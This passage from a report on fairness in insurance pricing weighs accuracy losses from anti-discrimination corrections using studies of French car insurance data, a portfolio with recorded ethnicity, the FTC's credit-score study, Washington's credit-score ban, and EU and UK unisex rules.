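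Beyond the flat part of the curve, each person whose decision changes adds to the loss of accuracy by the distance between their risk and the cutoff. With a cutoff of 10%, accepting someone with an 11% risk adds 0.01, while accepting someone with a 30% risk adds 0.20. The total depends on how closely the outcome is related to the protected attribute. If the features that predict claims are poor predictors of group membership, a fairness rule changes few decisions. Menon and Williamson also prove that the curve bends upwards when fairness is measured by the difference in acceptance rates, a common measure, so each further improvement in fairness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Partial price corrections follow the same pattern when the insurer measures the loss by squared error.

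### What limited data add

The minimum costs assume that the insurer knows every expected claim exactly. With real data, it also makes estimation errors. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the total error must be at least the larger of two amounts: the best achievable estimation error without any fairness rule, and the minimum cost of the rule. For a linear model with p rating factors, K groups and n records, the estimation error is roughly

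σ² × (p + K)/n,

where σ² is the variance of the claim noise. Take the noise variance of 350,000 from the earlier two-class example, with 30 rating factors and two groups. Estimation error then matches the €67 cost of full parity at about 2,500 policies. In a much smaller portfolio, poor estimates can matter more than the fairness rule. In a much larger one, estimation error nearly disappears, while the cost of the rule stays the same.

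Satisfying parity takes less information than predicting claims. Chzhen and colleagues' correction needs the rating factors and protected attribute of a sample of customers, but not their claims. It can be applied to any pricing model, however inaccurate. If the smaller group has N customers in the sample, the share of people paying less than any given amount differs between the groups by at most 6/√(N + 1) on average. This limit is about 6 percentage points when N is 10,000 and 1 point when N is 360,000.

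The discrimination-free price is harder to estimate, because it relies on the expected cost of every combination of rating factors and protected attribute, including rare ones. In the smoking example, men who smoke have only 24 years of cover and four claims, but their estimated claim frequency gets 55% of the weight in the smokers' price. If claim counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the price is about 0.050 claims a year, compared with 0.038 for the unawareness price. The correction is only 0.03, so an insurer with so little data could not tell whether it had improved the price.

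*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies how estimation error affects each of two groups when one linear model serves both. It defines fairness as equal prediction errors, which suits premiums poorly, but its findings on limited data do not depend on that definition. Even if estimation raises the overall error only slightly, it can increase one group's error while reducing the other's. A model can therefore depart from the balance between groups that a regulator or insurer intended.

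More data help, but how much depends on which group they come from. If the insurer already knows how the rating factors are distributed in each group, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting more claims data from groups that its objective weights more heavily or whose outcomes and rating factors vary more. If it must also estimate those distributions, and the rating factors predict claims very differently in the two groups, they recommend collecting similar numbers of records from both. In that case, an insurer with few customers from a minority group would do better to collect more data on that group than to add records from the majority.

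## What tests on insurance data found

On real claims data, a fairness correction can reduce accuracy by more than the theoretical minimum, or appear to increase it. Two of the most detailed comparisons use the same French car insurance data, with sex as the protected attribute.

### Adjusting the rating factors

In *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*, Xin and Huang (2024) analysed 100,000 third-party liability policies from 2009 and 2010, which the French Institute of Actuaries had used for a pricing competition. They predicted the cost of damage to other people's property from the driver's age and claims record, the car's group and value, the population density where the driver lived, and a score built from other details, such as occupation and region. They fitted each type of price with a GLM and with XGBoost, then rescaled the results so that total premiums matched.

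Besides the best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free prices, Xin and Huang tested two *pre-processing* methods, which change the rating factors before anyone fits a model. The *disparate impact remover* gives a rating factor the same distribution in every protected group:

1. Find the customer's rank on that factor within their own group.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group.
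3. Replace the customer's value with the median of those values.

Suppose a man of 36 is older than 30% of male drivers, and a woman of 32 is older than 30% of female drivers. The model then treats both as 34-year-olds. This method resembles the barycentre method, except that it changes the rating factors instead of the prices. It needs factors that can be ranked, so it doesn't work for postcodes or occupations.

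The other method uses *orthogonalized predictors*. The insurer predicts each rating factor from the protected attribute by linear regression and keeps only the part that the regression does not explain:

X* = X − (b₀ + b₁D)

With two groups, this amounts to subtracting the group's average. If male drivers are 44 on average and female drivers 40, a man of 44 and a woman of 40 both get a value of zero. The adjusted ages have the same average in both groups, but one group's ages may still be more spread out.

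Both methods handle one factor at a time, so neither guarantees demographic parity. For example, even if age and engine power each have the same distribution for both sexes, young men might still drive powerful cars more often than young women.

Both methods also require the customer's sex when the insurer quotes a price. A man and a woman with the same age, car and claims record can therefore get different quotes, which the European Union bans. The discrimination-free price requires data on sex only to fit the model, and the unawareness price never requires it.

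Xin and Huang also tried a compromise that aims at conditional demographic parity by adjusting only the factors a regulator has not accepted as legitimate. They varied the list of unaccepted factors to see how much the choice mattered.

### When a correction seems to improve accuracy

In every scenario, the best-estimate price was the most accurate and had the largest price gap between men and women. XGBoost was more accurate than the GLM. Men cost more to insure than women at every age, but when Xin and Huang left sex out of the pricing model, women paid more than men on average because the women in the data were younger, and younger drivers cost more to insure.

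Adjusting age, or the score built from other details, produced prices that were both more equal and more accurate than the unawareness price. Adjusting population density made prices less accurate. The gain from adjusting age probably arises because the adjustment lets sex back into the quote, so it may not show that fairness is possible without losing accuracy. The disparate impact remover lowered men's ages and raised women's. Because the model charges younger drivers more, a man then pays more than a woman of the same age, which matches the difference in their actual costs. An insurer that may not use sex in its quotes cannot make this gain.

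Xin and Huang judged fairness by adapting the four-fifths rule from US employment law, requiring the ratio between the two groups' average premiums to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. Every pricing method that left out sex or corrected for it passed in every scenario. The test is too loose to show much about the corrections, since leaving out sex was enough to pass.

The test also cannot detect proxy discrimination. In one scenario, Xin and Huang added an artificial proxy for each driver's sex, made up of ten simulated yes-or-no variables. A typical variable was "yes" for 60% of men and 40% of women. Ten such variables together would identify a driver's sex correctly about 73% of the time if there were equal numbers of men and women. Xin and Huang then ranked the prices that passed the test by accuracy, and the XGBoost unawareness price came first. Such a ranking favors models that infer sex from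 other variables, as long as average premiums stay within the limits.

Without the artificial clue, the unawareness and discrimination-free prices performed similarly. Proxy discrimination by sex therefore seems to have been small in the original data, which makes this dataset a weak test of how much removing such discrimination reduces performance.

### From RMSE to euros

Boonen, Fan and Quan's *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* used the same French data and a smaller French dataset of 17,001 policies. The table shows the paper's RMSEs and group ratios for XGBoost on the larger dataset. The root of the excess error is this report's calculation from those RMSEs. For the unawareness price, it is √(462.37² − 459.10²) ≈ €55.

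| Price | RMSE | Increase in RMSE | Root of excess error | Ratio of group averages | Needs sex when quoting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 459.10 | – | – | 0.74 | yes |
| Unawareness | 462.37 | 0.7% | €55 | 0.89 | no |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.5% | €45 | 0.88 | no |
| Barycentre | 461.32 | 0.5% | €45 | 0.89 | yes |
| Orthogonalized | 465.78 | 1.5% | €79 | 0.95 | yes |
| Synthetic control | 462.90 | 0.8% | €59 | 0.89 | no |
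| Ensemble | 462.71 | 0.8% | €58 | 0.94 | yes |

No correction raises RMSE by more than 1.5%, but the typical change in a customer's price is between €45 and €79. Boonen and colleagues do not give an average premium. A €45 change would be 45% of a €100 premium, but only 15% of a €300 premium. The prices are only for insurance against damage to other people's property, so an average near €100 is more plausible.

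Chance variation in claims is unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy between the best-estimate and unawareness prices. If the RMSEs were calculated on all 100,000 policies, chance would typically change the difference between the two mean squared errors by a few hundred, but the actual difference is about 3,000.

The conversion to euros also assumes that the best-estimate model predicts true expected claims, which is doubtful. In theory, no price based on the rating factors alone can be more accurate than the unawareness price. Yet the discrimination-free price, which also uses only the rating factors when quoting, has a lower RMSE here. Boonen and colleagues do not state whether they calculated RMSE on policies held out from fitting. If they used the policies the models were fitted to, the best-estimate model would look more accurate than it is, because it had one more variable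 with which to fit chance patterns. The discrimination-free and barycentre prices would share that advantage, because both start from the best-estimate model's predictions. The amounts in euros would then be too high for the unawareness price and unreliable for the others.

The barycentre method gives both sexes the same distribution of prices, so the ratio of their average prices should be very close to 1, but the published ratio is 0.89. Boonen and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's dependence on proxy variables, which the method does not change. That dependence should not matter, because the method equalises the final prices whatever produced them. Their calculation probably differs from the formula they give, so the €45 is not a good estimate of what demographic parity costs.

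The published ratios give a better estimate. In the best-estimate model, women pay 26% less than men on average. If this gap matches the gap in their claims and the two groups are equally large, any price list that gives both sexes the same average premium has a root excess error of at least 15% of the average premium. Parity therefore reduces accuracy considerably in this portfolio, even though none of the RMSE figures shows it.

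### Which sex paid more?

The ratios are hard to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. Boonen and colleagues define the ratio as women's average premium divided by men's. They write that leaving out sex raised it from below 1 to above 1 in the larger dataset, but their table gives 0.89, which would mean that women still paid 11% less than men on average.

The table may differ from the text because it divides the smaller average by the larger one, though Boonen and colleagues do not say that it does. If so, women would have paid about 12% more than men, which would agree with the text and with what Xin and Huang found in the same data.

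The two studies also give opposite reasons for the change. Boonen and colleagues attribute it to a concentration of elderly women, and Xin and Huang to a larger share of young women. Xin and Huang's explanation has better support because they plotted the ages of both sexes and found more young women than young men.

On the literal reading, deleting the sex variable narrowed a gap in average premiums that partly reflected risk. On the other reading, it reversed the gap, so the group with lower claims paid the higher average premium.

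### Corrections that still use sex

The orthogonalized price came closest to equal average prices for men and women and lost the most accuracy. An insurer must know a new customer's sex to pre-process that customer's rating factors, although Boonen and colleagues describe the price as not using sex at the point of sale because they use it only in pre-processing.

Their own results support this objection. They used a causal forest, a method that groups similar policyholders and compares women's prices with men's within each group. In the median case, women paid about €20 less than similar men under the best-estimate price, about €6 less under the orthogonalized price, and about €1 more under the discrimination-free price. The discrimination-free price cannot depend on sex once the rating factors are known, so the €1 gap reflects imperfect matching. The €6 gap is well above that, which suggests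 that the orthogonalized price differs between similar men and women.

The *synthetic control* method in the table changes the claims data instead of the rating factors. For each woman, it finds a weighted mix of men with similar rating factors and uses the weighted average of their claims as a substitute claim. It does the reverse for each man. The insurer then trains the model on the average of each person's own claim and substitute claim. If the matching works well, the expected value of that average is the discrimination-free price with equal weights for men and women. An insurer can also calculate a discrimination-free price directly. The synthetic control method had a higher RMSE than the direct calculation, possibly because of matching errors or because the two methods used different weights.

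Researchers normally check a synthetic control against data from before an event, such as the start of a new policy. Boonen and colleagues acknowledge that this check is impossible here because a person's sex is not an event with a period before it. Other causal approaches also depend on assumptions about why sex and the rating factors are related. Boonen and colleagues cite Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), who use causal inference to assess the fairness properties of five approaches.

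The ensemble in the table combines the orthogonalized and synthetic control prices through a small neural network. Boonen and colleagues chose its settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best. They scored each candidate on accuracy and three kinds of fairness. For XGBoost, the algorithm also found a solution with very poor accuracy and nearly perfect fairness scores, which they interpret as a model that charges everyone the same price.

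A flat price does well partly because of how the study measured fairness between individuals. It compared each policyholder with the most similar other policyholder and divided the difference in price by the difference in rating factors. The score is the 95th percentile of these ratios, and lower is better. A flat price scores zero, so the measure penalises risk differentiation even where it is justified. The ensemble scored 9% lower than the best-estimate price, but this may only be because its prices were flatter. The comparison table has no measure of ranking or price spread that could show whether this was the reason.

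### Which customers would leave

Xin and Huang used double lift charts to examine what would happen if one insurer voluntarily adopted a corrected price while a competitor charged the unawareness price from a GLM. If the insurer used a GLM with all rating factors adjusted, it would lose relatively high-risk customers and gain low-risk ones overall, but the reverse would happen among women. If it used XGBoost with adjusted factors, it would attract low-risk customers of both sexes.

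The XGBoost comparison changes both the algorithm and the fairness correction, so XGBoost's greater accuracy may explain the result. Boonen and colleagues also compared corrected XGBoost prices with XGBoost unawareness prices, which keeps the algorithm the same. They found that the corrected XGBoost prices tended to attract higher-risk customers, while corrected GLM prices tended to attract lower-risk ones. Whether a corrected price looks commercially attractive can therefore depend on the model and on what the competitor charges. The charts show which customers would find a cheaper price, but not how many would switch.

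### A portfolio with recorded ethnicity

Data on ethnicity are much rarer. Lindholm and colleagues (2026) used comprehensive car insurance policies from a large multinational insurer that records ethnicity to monitor who buys cover but does not use it in pricing. The data date from around 2000 and include 41,608 claims over about 165,500 years of cover. To protect the insurer, the paper numbers the five ethnic groups instead of naming them. Group 1 had 36.5 claims per 100 years of cover, while the other groups had between 23.4 and 25.9.

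Lindholm and colleagues fitted neural networks to predict claim frequency. They measured unfairness as the share of price variance that comes from differences between the groups' average prices. This share was 8.9% for the best-estimate price, 6.4% for the unawareness price and 5.3% for the discrimination-free price. Most of the difference between groups therefore remained after the correction for proxy discrimination, as in the postcode example.

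They also measured proxy discrimination as the squared distance between a price and the closest price without a proxy effect, divided by the variance of the original price. For the unawareness price, this was 0.00277. The study does not report the lost accuracy, but this figure gives a minimum, because among prices that do not use ethnicity, moving away from the unawareness price adds exactly the squared distance to the mean squared error. Removing the proxy effect therefore raises the mean squared error by at least 0.277% of the variance of prices, which corresponds to a typical price change of about 5% of their standard deviation.

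The claim counts make it possible to express this in claims a year. If the model's average prediction for each group matches that group's actual average, best-estimate prices have a standard deviation of about 0.12 claims a year. Five per cent of that is about 0.006, or 2.5% of the average frequency of 0.25. Demographic parity would add much more error, because any prices with equal averages across the five groups would have a root excess error of at least 0.036 claims a year, or 14% of the average frequency.

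Some drivers were affected much more than is typical. Proxy discrimination was highest for drivers aged around 20 in group 1. For some of them, the unawareness price was up to 0.06 claims a year higher than the closest price without a proxy effect. That is nearly a quarter of the average claim frequency and about ten times the typical change. Correcting for the proxy effect could greatly reduce these drivers' premiums, which a regulator would miss by looking only at the loss of accuracy across the portfolio.

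One rating factor, anonymised as "covariate 17", contributed most to the proxy effect. Its third level applied to 17.1% of group 1 but to no more than 1.8% of any other group. Although group 1 accounts for under 9% of the cover, it makes up about two-thirds of the people at that level when these percentages are weighted by each group's share of the cover. If a model sets higher premiums for people at that level, the increase is partly based on their probable ethnicity.

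Lindholm and colleagues also divided the proxy effect among the rating factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Two factors had negative contributions, meaning that including them reduced proxy discrimination, so banning them could increase it.

### The narrow base of evidence

The two French studies both find that the best-estimate price is the most accurate, but they share 100,000 policies, so neither independently confirms the other. Their disagreements show how much the results depend on choices that a reader may not notice, such as which factors to adjust and which model to use as the benchmark. Other researchers can repeat the French tests because the data are public, but not the tests on the ethnicity portfolio, which is confidential.

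Almost all of this evidence comes from car insurance. The driver's age and vehicle have strong direct effects on car claims, and Lindholm and colleagues give this as one reason the proxy effect was a small part of price variation in their portfolio. The costs may be different in life insurance or annuities, where insurers may have fewer variables that can substitute for sex. The French studies compare expected claim costs rather than the prices customers pay, and Xin and Huang warn that the two can differ considerably when insurers also base prices on how likely customers are to shop around.

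### When insurers do not know the protected attribute

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that methods for removing discrimination typically assume that the insurer has data on the protected attribute. Insurers often lack this data because customers may be unwilling to reveal their ethnicity, and some insurers avoid collecting such information.

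If some customers do disclose it, an insurer could fit the best-estimate model on those customers alone, but this wastes the other claims records. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, designed a neural network that uses all of them. It takes only the rating factors as inputs and produces three kinds of output:

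- a best-estimate price for each protected group, μ(x, d);
- the probability that the customer belongs to each group, p_d(x);
- the unawareness price, calculated from the other two.

Training reduces the errors in all three outputs for customers whose group is known, but only the error in the unawareness price for everyone else. Claims from customers whose group is unknown still improve the group prices, because the unawareness price is an average of those prices. After training, the insurer can calculate a discrimination-free price without asking new customers for the protected attribute.

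Lindholm and colleagues tested the network on 100,000 simulated health insurance policies, with age and smoking as the rating factors and sex as the protected attribute. Because the data were simulated, they knew the true expected claims and could measure each model's error directly, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect model. With sex known for everyone, the divergence was 0.00022 for an ordinary neural network, 0.00028 for the new network and 0.00052 for boosted trees. These correspond to typical errors of roughly 3%, 3.5% and 5% in the expected number of claims. The extra outputs therefore reduced accuracy slightly when no data were missing.

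When sex was missing for some policies, the new network was much more accurate than an ordinary one trained only on the complete records. Its advantage was greatest when most of the information was missing. It was also more accurate when the gaps were not random, as may happen in practice if people who decline to answer differ from those who agree. But the simulation had only two rating factors, and a real insurer may use dozens.

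Another option is to collect *privatized* attributes, which contain deliberate random errors so that no single answer reveals a person's group. Suppose that customers in the simple postcode case report their ethnicity through an app that switches one answer in five at random. People recorded as group A then pay €132 on average and those recorded as group B pay €168, a gap of €36. Because the insurer knows the error rate, it can divide this gap by 0.6 to recover the true gap of €60. However, the insurer needs about 2.8 times as many customers to estimate the gap as precisely as it could with the true answers.

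This correction works because the app's errors do not depend on where people live. When an insurer infers ethnicity from names and addresses, the errors can depend on the postcode, in which case no single number can correct them. If the insurer labels everyone in North as group A, it cannot estimate what someone in group B would cost there, so it cannot calculate the discrimination-free price.

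## What happened when rating factors were banned or tested

When a regulator bans a rating factor, insurers may rely more on the factors they have left, and customers may switch or give up their cover. Deleting the factor from a pricing model doesn't show these responses. A ban can make predictions worse, shift prices between groups or drive people out of the market, and any of these can happen without the others. Researchers can test the effect on predictions with old claims records, but to measure the other two, they have to observe a market with a ban and estimate what would have happened there without it.

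### Credit scores and car insurance claims

A credit-based insurance score summarises someone's credit history, including late payments, debts relative to credit limits and the age of their accounts. Insurers use it to predict claims, not to judge whether a customer will pay the premium. In 2003, the US Congress ordered an inquiry into whether these scores predict claims and whether they stand in for ethnicity. The Federal Trade Commission published the resulting report, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, in 2007.

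Five insurers, which together held 27% of the US car insurance market, supplied records of 1.4 million policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The agency did most of its analysis on a sub-sample of about 275,000 policies, for which it had ethnicity data from the Social Security Administration. It filled gaps in that data using Hispanic surnames and census data, then weighted the sample to match the ethnicity and neighbourhood income of the country's car owners. Insurers had probably set most of the premiums in these records without scores, so the agency compared the claim costs predicted by models with and without scores.

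Scores predicted claims well, even after the agency adjusted for factors such as age and driving record. Drivers in the lowest tenth of scores cost 1.7 times as much as those in the highest tenth for damage to other people's property, and 2.2 times as much for injuries to other people. For collision damage and for theft and similar losses, the ratio was about 2. Low scorers mostly made more claims rather than larger ones. The lowest tenth still made only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, compared with 5 in the highest tenth, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular driver will claim.

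Using scores lowered the predicted cost for 59% of customers, with a median fall of 13%, and raised it for 41%, with a median rise of 16%. Half the predictions in each group changed by at least the group's median, so the root mean square change across all customers was at least 10%. If the model with scores is closer to the truth, banning scores would add pricing errors of at least that size.

### Which groups the scores affected

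| | Median position among all scores | Change in average predicted cost from using scores | The same change without the proxy effect | Claims paid per $100 of premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 23rd percentile | +10.0% | +8.9% | $80 |
| Hispanics | 32nd percentile | +4.2% | +3.5% | $81 |
| Asians | 52nd percentile | −4.9% | −4.8% | $67 |
| Non-Hispanic whites | 54th percentile | −1.6% | −1.4% | $62 |

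Lower scores were associated with higher claims within each ethnic group, which would not happen if scores were only a stand-in for ethnicity. The pattern was less certain for Asians, the smallest group, for whom the difference in claims between the lowest and highest tenths of scores was statistically significant only for theft and similar losses.

To measure the proxy effect, the agency added ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its claims model and re-estimated the effect of the scores. It then recalculated each customer's predicted cost with this new effect, left out the effects of ethnicity and income, and scaled the predictions up to match total claims. In a model that multiplies its factors together, these steps give the discrimination-free price when applied to every rating factor. The agency corrected only the scores, so the other factors kept their proxy effects.

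The correction removed about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth of the increase for Hispanics. The proxy effect was absent for damage to other people's property and largest for theft and similar losses, where the ratio between the lowest and highest tenths fell from 1.95 to 1.74. The agency warned that its data had no good measure of local theft risk, so location may explain part of this apparent effect of ethnicity.

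Other rating factors also acted as proxies. Adding a measure of local accident costs raised the predicted cost for Hispanics by 3.3%, or by 2.2% when the agency controlled for ethnicity and income. By this measure, location had a larger proxy effect for Hispanics than credit scores did.

These estimates are probably somewhat too low because the agency had to infer some people's ethnicity. The estimated proxy effect shrank when the agency used only census data, which identify ethnicity less precisely. Any remaining errors in the main data would also tend to shrink the estimate.

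Most of the increase for African Americans and Hispanics remained after the correction, so the small proxy effect understates how much the scores affected prices. The scores moved average predicted costs further from demographic parity but probably closer to calibration within groups, so whether the increase counts against them depends on the fairness criterion. Calibration probably improved because African Americans and Hispanics had higher claims relative to their premiums than white drivers did (last column of the table), and the scores raised predicted costs for both groups. The figures do not show why claims differed.

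### The search for a score with smaller differences

Congress also asked whether another score could predict claims as well with smaller differences between groups. The agency built its own baseline score by choosing 15 of 180 credit variables, one at a time, for their power to predict claims. It then built two versions meant to keep the score from acting as a proxy for ethnicity. One controlled for ethnicity and income while choosing and weighting the variables, and the other used only white customers' data. Both versions predicted claims about as well as the baseline. Because the proxy effect was small to begin with, they left the differences between groups almost unchanged, although Asians scored somewhat lower in the version built on white customers.

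A third approach penalised variables that predicted ethnicity. At each step, the agency chose the variable with the highest value of

R²(claims)/largest R²(claims) − 2 × R²(ethnicity)/largest R²(ethnicity),

where R² is the share of variation that the variable explains. The resulting score contained no variable directly about late payments. The share of African Americans in the lowest tenth fell from 27% to 14%, but the score was much worse at predicting all four types of claim.

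The agency concluded that no alternative was readily available but accepted that someone might still find one. Its method was fairly crude, since it kept or rejected whole variables and treated all minorities as one group when measuring how well a variable predicted ethnicity. The result also depended heavily on the size of the penalty, as the differences between groups were much larger without the doubling in the formula. The experiment shows that one way of reducing the differences lost a lot of accuracy, but it doesn't show that every way would.

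### How far the data can be trusted

One of the agency's five commissioners voted against the study. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, objected that it relied on data the insurers had volunteered, although the agency could have ordered them to provide records, as it had ordered 99 companies to do for a study of petrol prices. Minorities and high-risk drivers were under-represented, and African Americans made up only 4.3% of the sub-sample before weighting and 8.4% after. Harbour also listed past claims and location among the missing risk factors, but the agency had added measures of both from other sources.

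In a joint statement, Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007) replied for the majority that the insurers had vouched for the data in writing and that a separate claims database showed the same relationship between scores and claims. The Texas insurance regulator, which had used its legal powers to get records directly from insurers, also found that low scorers had higher claims and that African Americans and Hispanics had lower scores. This is good support for the findings on prediction and group differences in scores, but weaker support for the exact size of the proxy effect, which depends more on how the agency measured ethnicity and location. Scores predicted claims about as well in the riskiest fifth of the agency's sample as in the whole sample.

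In a response published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), consumer and civil rights groups complained that nobody had explained why credit history predicts accidents. The agency tested one explanation, that people with low scores spend less on maintaining their cars. If that were the main reason, scores should matter much less for new cars. But drivers with the lowest tenth of scores cost 1.68 times as much as those with the highest tenth among the newest cars and 1.81 times as much among the oldest, so maintenance can explain only a small part of the difference. A factor can improve accuracy even if nobody can explain why, but a regulator may want an explanation before accepting it as legitimate. Leibowitz (2007), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, supported the study's release but called its results "no cause for celebration".

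The agency knew only the average income of each customer's neighbourhood. In *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016) studied households that bought both car and home insurance from one company, and used the insured value of the home as a second, household-level indicator of income. With either measure, credit-based scores did not act as a proxy for income. However, a sample of people who insure a home leaves out many of the poorest drivers, and the finding is about income rather than ethnicity.

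Huang and Hooker found a price gap between minority and white postcodes in Illinois even though their hypothetical customer had excellent credit in every postcode, so a ban on credit scores would not necessarily close the gap.

### Whether drivers went without insurance

If scores make insurance too expensive for some drivers, more people may drive uninsured. The Federal Trade Commission looked for this effect by comparing states that allowed scores with four that did not: California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and New Jersey. To track uninsured driving, it used claims that insured drivers make on their own policies after an accident with an uninsured driver. Between 1996 and 2003, these claims rose relative to ordinary injury claims in states that allowed scores and fell slightly in the other four.

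This is weak evidence that scores caused more uninsured driving. The gap opened between 1997 and 2000, when scores had probably not yet affected most premiums. There were also only four comparison states, so an unrelated change in any one of them could have caused the gap. The agency also looked at state-run schemes for drivers whom no private insurer will accept. The schemes' share of the market followed almost the same path in both sets of states.

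The agency tested for adverse selection by looking at deductibles, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves. Lower-risk drivers tended to choose higher deductibles, and so bought less cover, which is consistent with adverse selection. The pattern remained after the agency took scores into account, so the data provide little evidence that scores were preventing adverse selection or that a ban would cause it.

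### Washington's temporary ban on credit scores

In 2021, Washington State's insurance commissioner banned insurers from using credit scores to price car, home and renters' insurance. HeraldNet's *With credit scores out, will insurers cut or hike your rate?* reports that the ban covered new policies from 20 June and existing ones from their next renewal. By mid-May, the ten largest car insurers, with 60% of the market, had filed new prices without credit scores, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2021).

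The commissioner expected as many premium increases as decreases. The federal study would have suggested more increases than decreases, because scores had lowered the predicted cost for 59% of drivers. A court overturned the ban about a year after it began.

Blonz, Hossain and colleagues used the ban to study home insurance in *Pricing Protection*. In their data on about 70 million policies nationwide, homeowners with low credit scores paid 24% more for identical cover than those with high scores, and adjusting for location and disaster risk did not change the gap. But the gap might also reflect other differences, if homeowners with low scores had made more claims in the past or were less likely to get a discount for buying home and car insurance together. The ban made it possible to separate these explanations because it changed how insurers could use credit scores without changing anyone's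 claims history.

After the ban, the link between credit scores and premiums weakened considerably. This is the best evidence here that restricting credit scores shifts prices between groups, because it comes from a real change in the rules. It doesn't directly show whether prices became less accurate, but they probably did if scores predict home insurance claims, as the Texas regulator found. An actuary at the insurer MetLife also found in 2000 that claims on home policies, relative to premiums, were over 90% higher for customers with the worst credit records than for those with the best. A one-year ban is too short to show whether insurers would have found substitutes for credit scores, or whether customers facing higher premiums would eventually have bought less cover.

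Campaigners often cite a larger gap. The Consumer Federation of America's *Penalized* (2025) found that a low credit score adds $1,996 a year, or 99%, to a typical homeowner's premium. It applied the rates insurers file with regulators to one hypothetical homeowner, whereas Blonz and colleagues compared actual policies. Real customers can switch to an insurer that gives credit less weight, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies may also define low and high scores differently.

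Most states still allow insurers to use credit scores. *4 Reasons Why We Should Ban the Use of Credit Scores* (Norman and Nagy, 2026) reports that only three states forbid their use in home insurance. For car insurance, *The Credit Score Tax*, by the price-comparison site MoneyGeek, reports bans in four states and bills introduced in six more in 2026 to restrict or end the practice.

### The European ban on sex-based premiums

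There are few good measurements of how the European Union's 2012 ban on sex-based premiums changed men's and women's motor premiums. The ban took effect for every insurer in the EU on the same day, so none could serve as a comparison group. A simple before-and-after figure would mix the ban's effect with every other change in claims and competition.

In theory, unisex pricing should raise prices for the lower-risk sex, and adverse selection may also raise the average price. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, describes empirical estimates that supported the prediction of a higher average price.

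Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2016), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, examined whether other rating factors would act as proxies for sex. Using one car insurer's data from before the ban, they compared the unawareness price, the industry's usual approach, with a price that removed the direct effect of sex without letting other factors replace it. They found that proxy effects were likely to influence the prices of young and old drivers under the usual approach.

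This shows what happens if an insurer follows the usual approach, even without intending to get around the ban, but not how much insurers actually relied on correlated factors after 2012. To find that out, researchers would need to compare price lists from before and after the ban and check whether factors more common among men, such as large engines, gained more weight than changes in claims could explain.

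Which sex benefits from a ban depends on the market. Before California banned sex as a factor in car insurance prices in January 2019, American women over 25 often paid more than otherwise identical men, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *What?* (2019). The difference was most common between the ages of 40 and 60.

The evidence on how customers responded is better in German health insurance, where some people can choose between public and private cover. The ban on gender-based pricing made private cover relatively cheaper for women and more expensive for men. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* used a long-running household survey to compare how often women and men switched before and after the ban. Women became more likely to move into private insurance, relative to men. The gap between women and men in switching back to the public system did not change.

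Because women have higher average health costs, private insurers' customers became more expensive to cover, while the public system's became cheaper. This is adverse selection between two parts of a market, which can happen without anyone going uninsured. The comparison supports a causal conclusion if women's and men's switching would have followed parallel trends without the ban. But the ban affected men too, so the study measures only the change in the difference between women's and men's switching, not how much of it came from women joining private insurance and how much from men staying away. The survey data were too imprecise to detect an effect on premiums.

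### A unisex rule when people must buy

An annuity pays a regular income for life in return for a lump sum. Women live longer on average, so they cost more to cover, and a rule that insurers must offer both sexes the same rates shifts money from men to women. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009), in *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation*, estimated the size of this shift in the United Kingdom. People there had to turn tax-favoured pension savings into an annuity at the time, but they could choose the type. The researchers estimated how long annuity buyers live, including differences that insurers can't observe, and calculated which contracts competing insurers would offer with and without the rule.

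They found that letting insurers offer several types of annuity could halve the transfer from men to women, compared with requiring everyone to buy the same one. For example, suppose one annuity pays €100 a year for life, while another pays €150 a year for ten years and €50 a year after that. Ignoring interest, someone who dies after ten years gets €1,000 from the first and €1,500 from the second. Someone who lives for 25 years gets €2,500 from the first and €2,250 from the second. People who expect to die sooner will prefer the second annuity, and more of them are men. Because its buyers die sooner, the insurer can offer it on better terms without asking anyone's sex.

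These estimates come from an economic model rather than an observed ban, so they depend on how well the model describes customers' choices and competition between insurers. They also apply to a market where purchase was compulsory, which still did not guarantee the full transfer because customers could choose between contracts. A regulator who checked only that women and men were offered the same price for each annuity would miss the effect of those choices.

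## What lost accuracy does to profits and customers

Inaccurate prices cost an insurer money when overcharged customers leave and undercharged ones join. The loss depends on how many customers switch, which the double lift charts in the two French studies could not measure.

### When only one insurer must obey the rule

Suppose two insurers each cover 500 low-risk customers, who each cost €100 a year in claims, and 500 high-risk customers, who each cost €300. Both add €20 to each policy for profit, so they charge low-risk customers €120 and high-risk customers €320. Ignoring expenses, each insurer earns €20,000 a year. A rule then forces the first insurer to charge everyone the same price, and it chooses €220.

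The first insurer's low-risk customers can now save €100 by switching to the second insurer, and the second insurer's high-risk customers can save €100 by switching to the first. If one in five customers in each of these groups switches, the first insurer has 400 low-risk and 600 high-risk customers. It collects €220,000 and pays out €220,000, so its profit falls to zero, while the second insurer still earns €20,000. To make €20 a policy again, the first insurer would have to charge €240, which would drive away more low-risk customers.

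If the rule instead moved prices by only €50, to €170 and €270, and half as many customers switched, the first insurer would lose €5,000. Doubling the pricing error quadruples the lost profit, because twice as many customers switch and each switch costs the insurer twice as much. If switching rises in proportion to the pricing error, then, lost profit is proportional to the square of that error. Yet if every claim is €2,000, the flat price that eliminates the profit raises RMSE by only 1.4%, as in the earlier two-class example.

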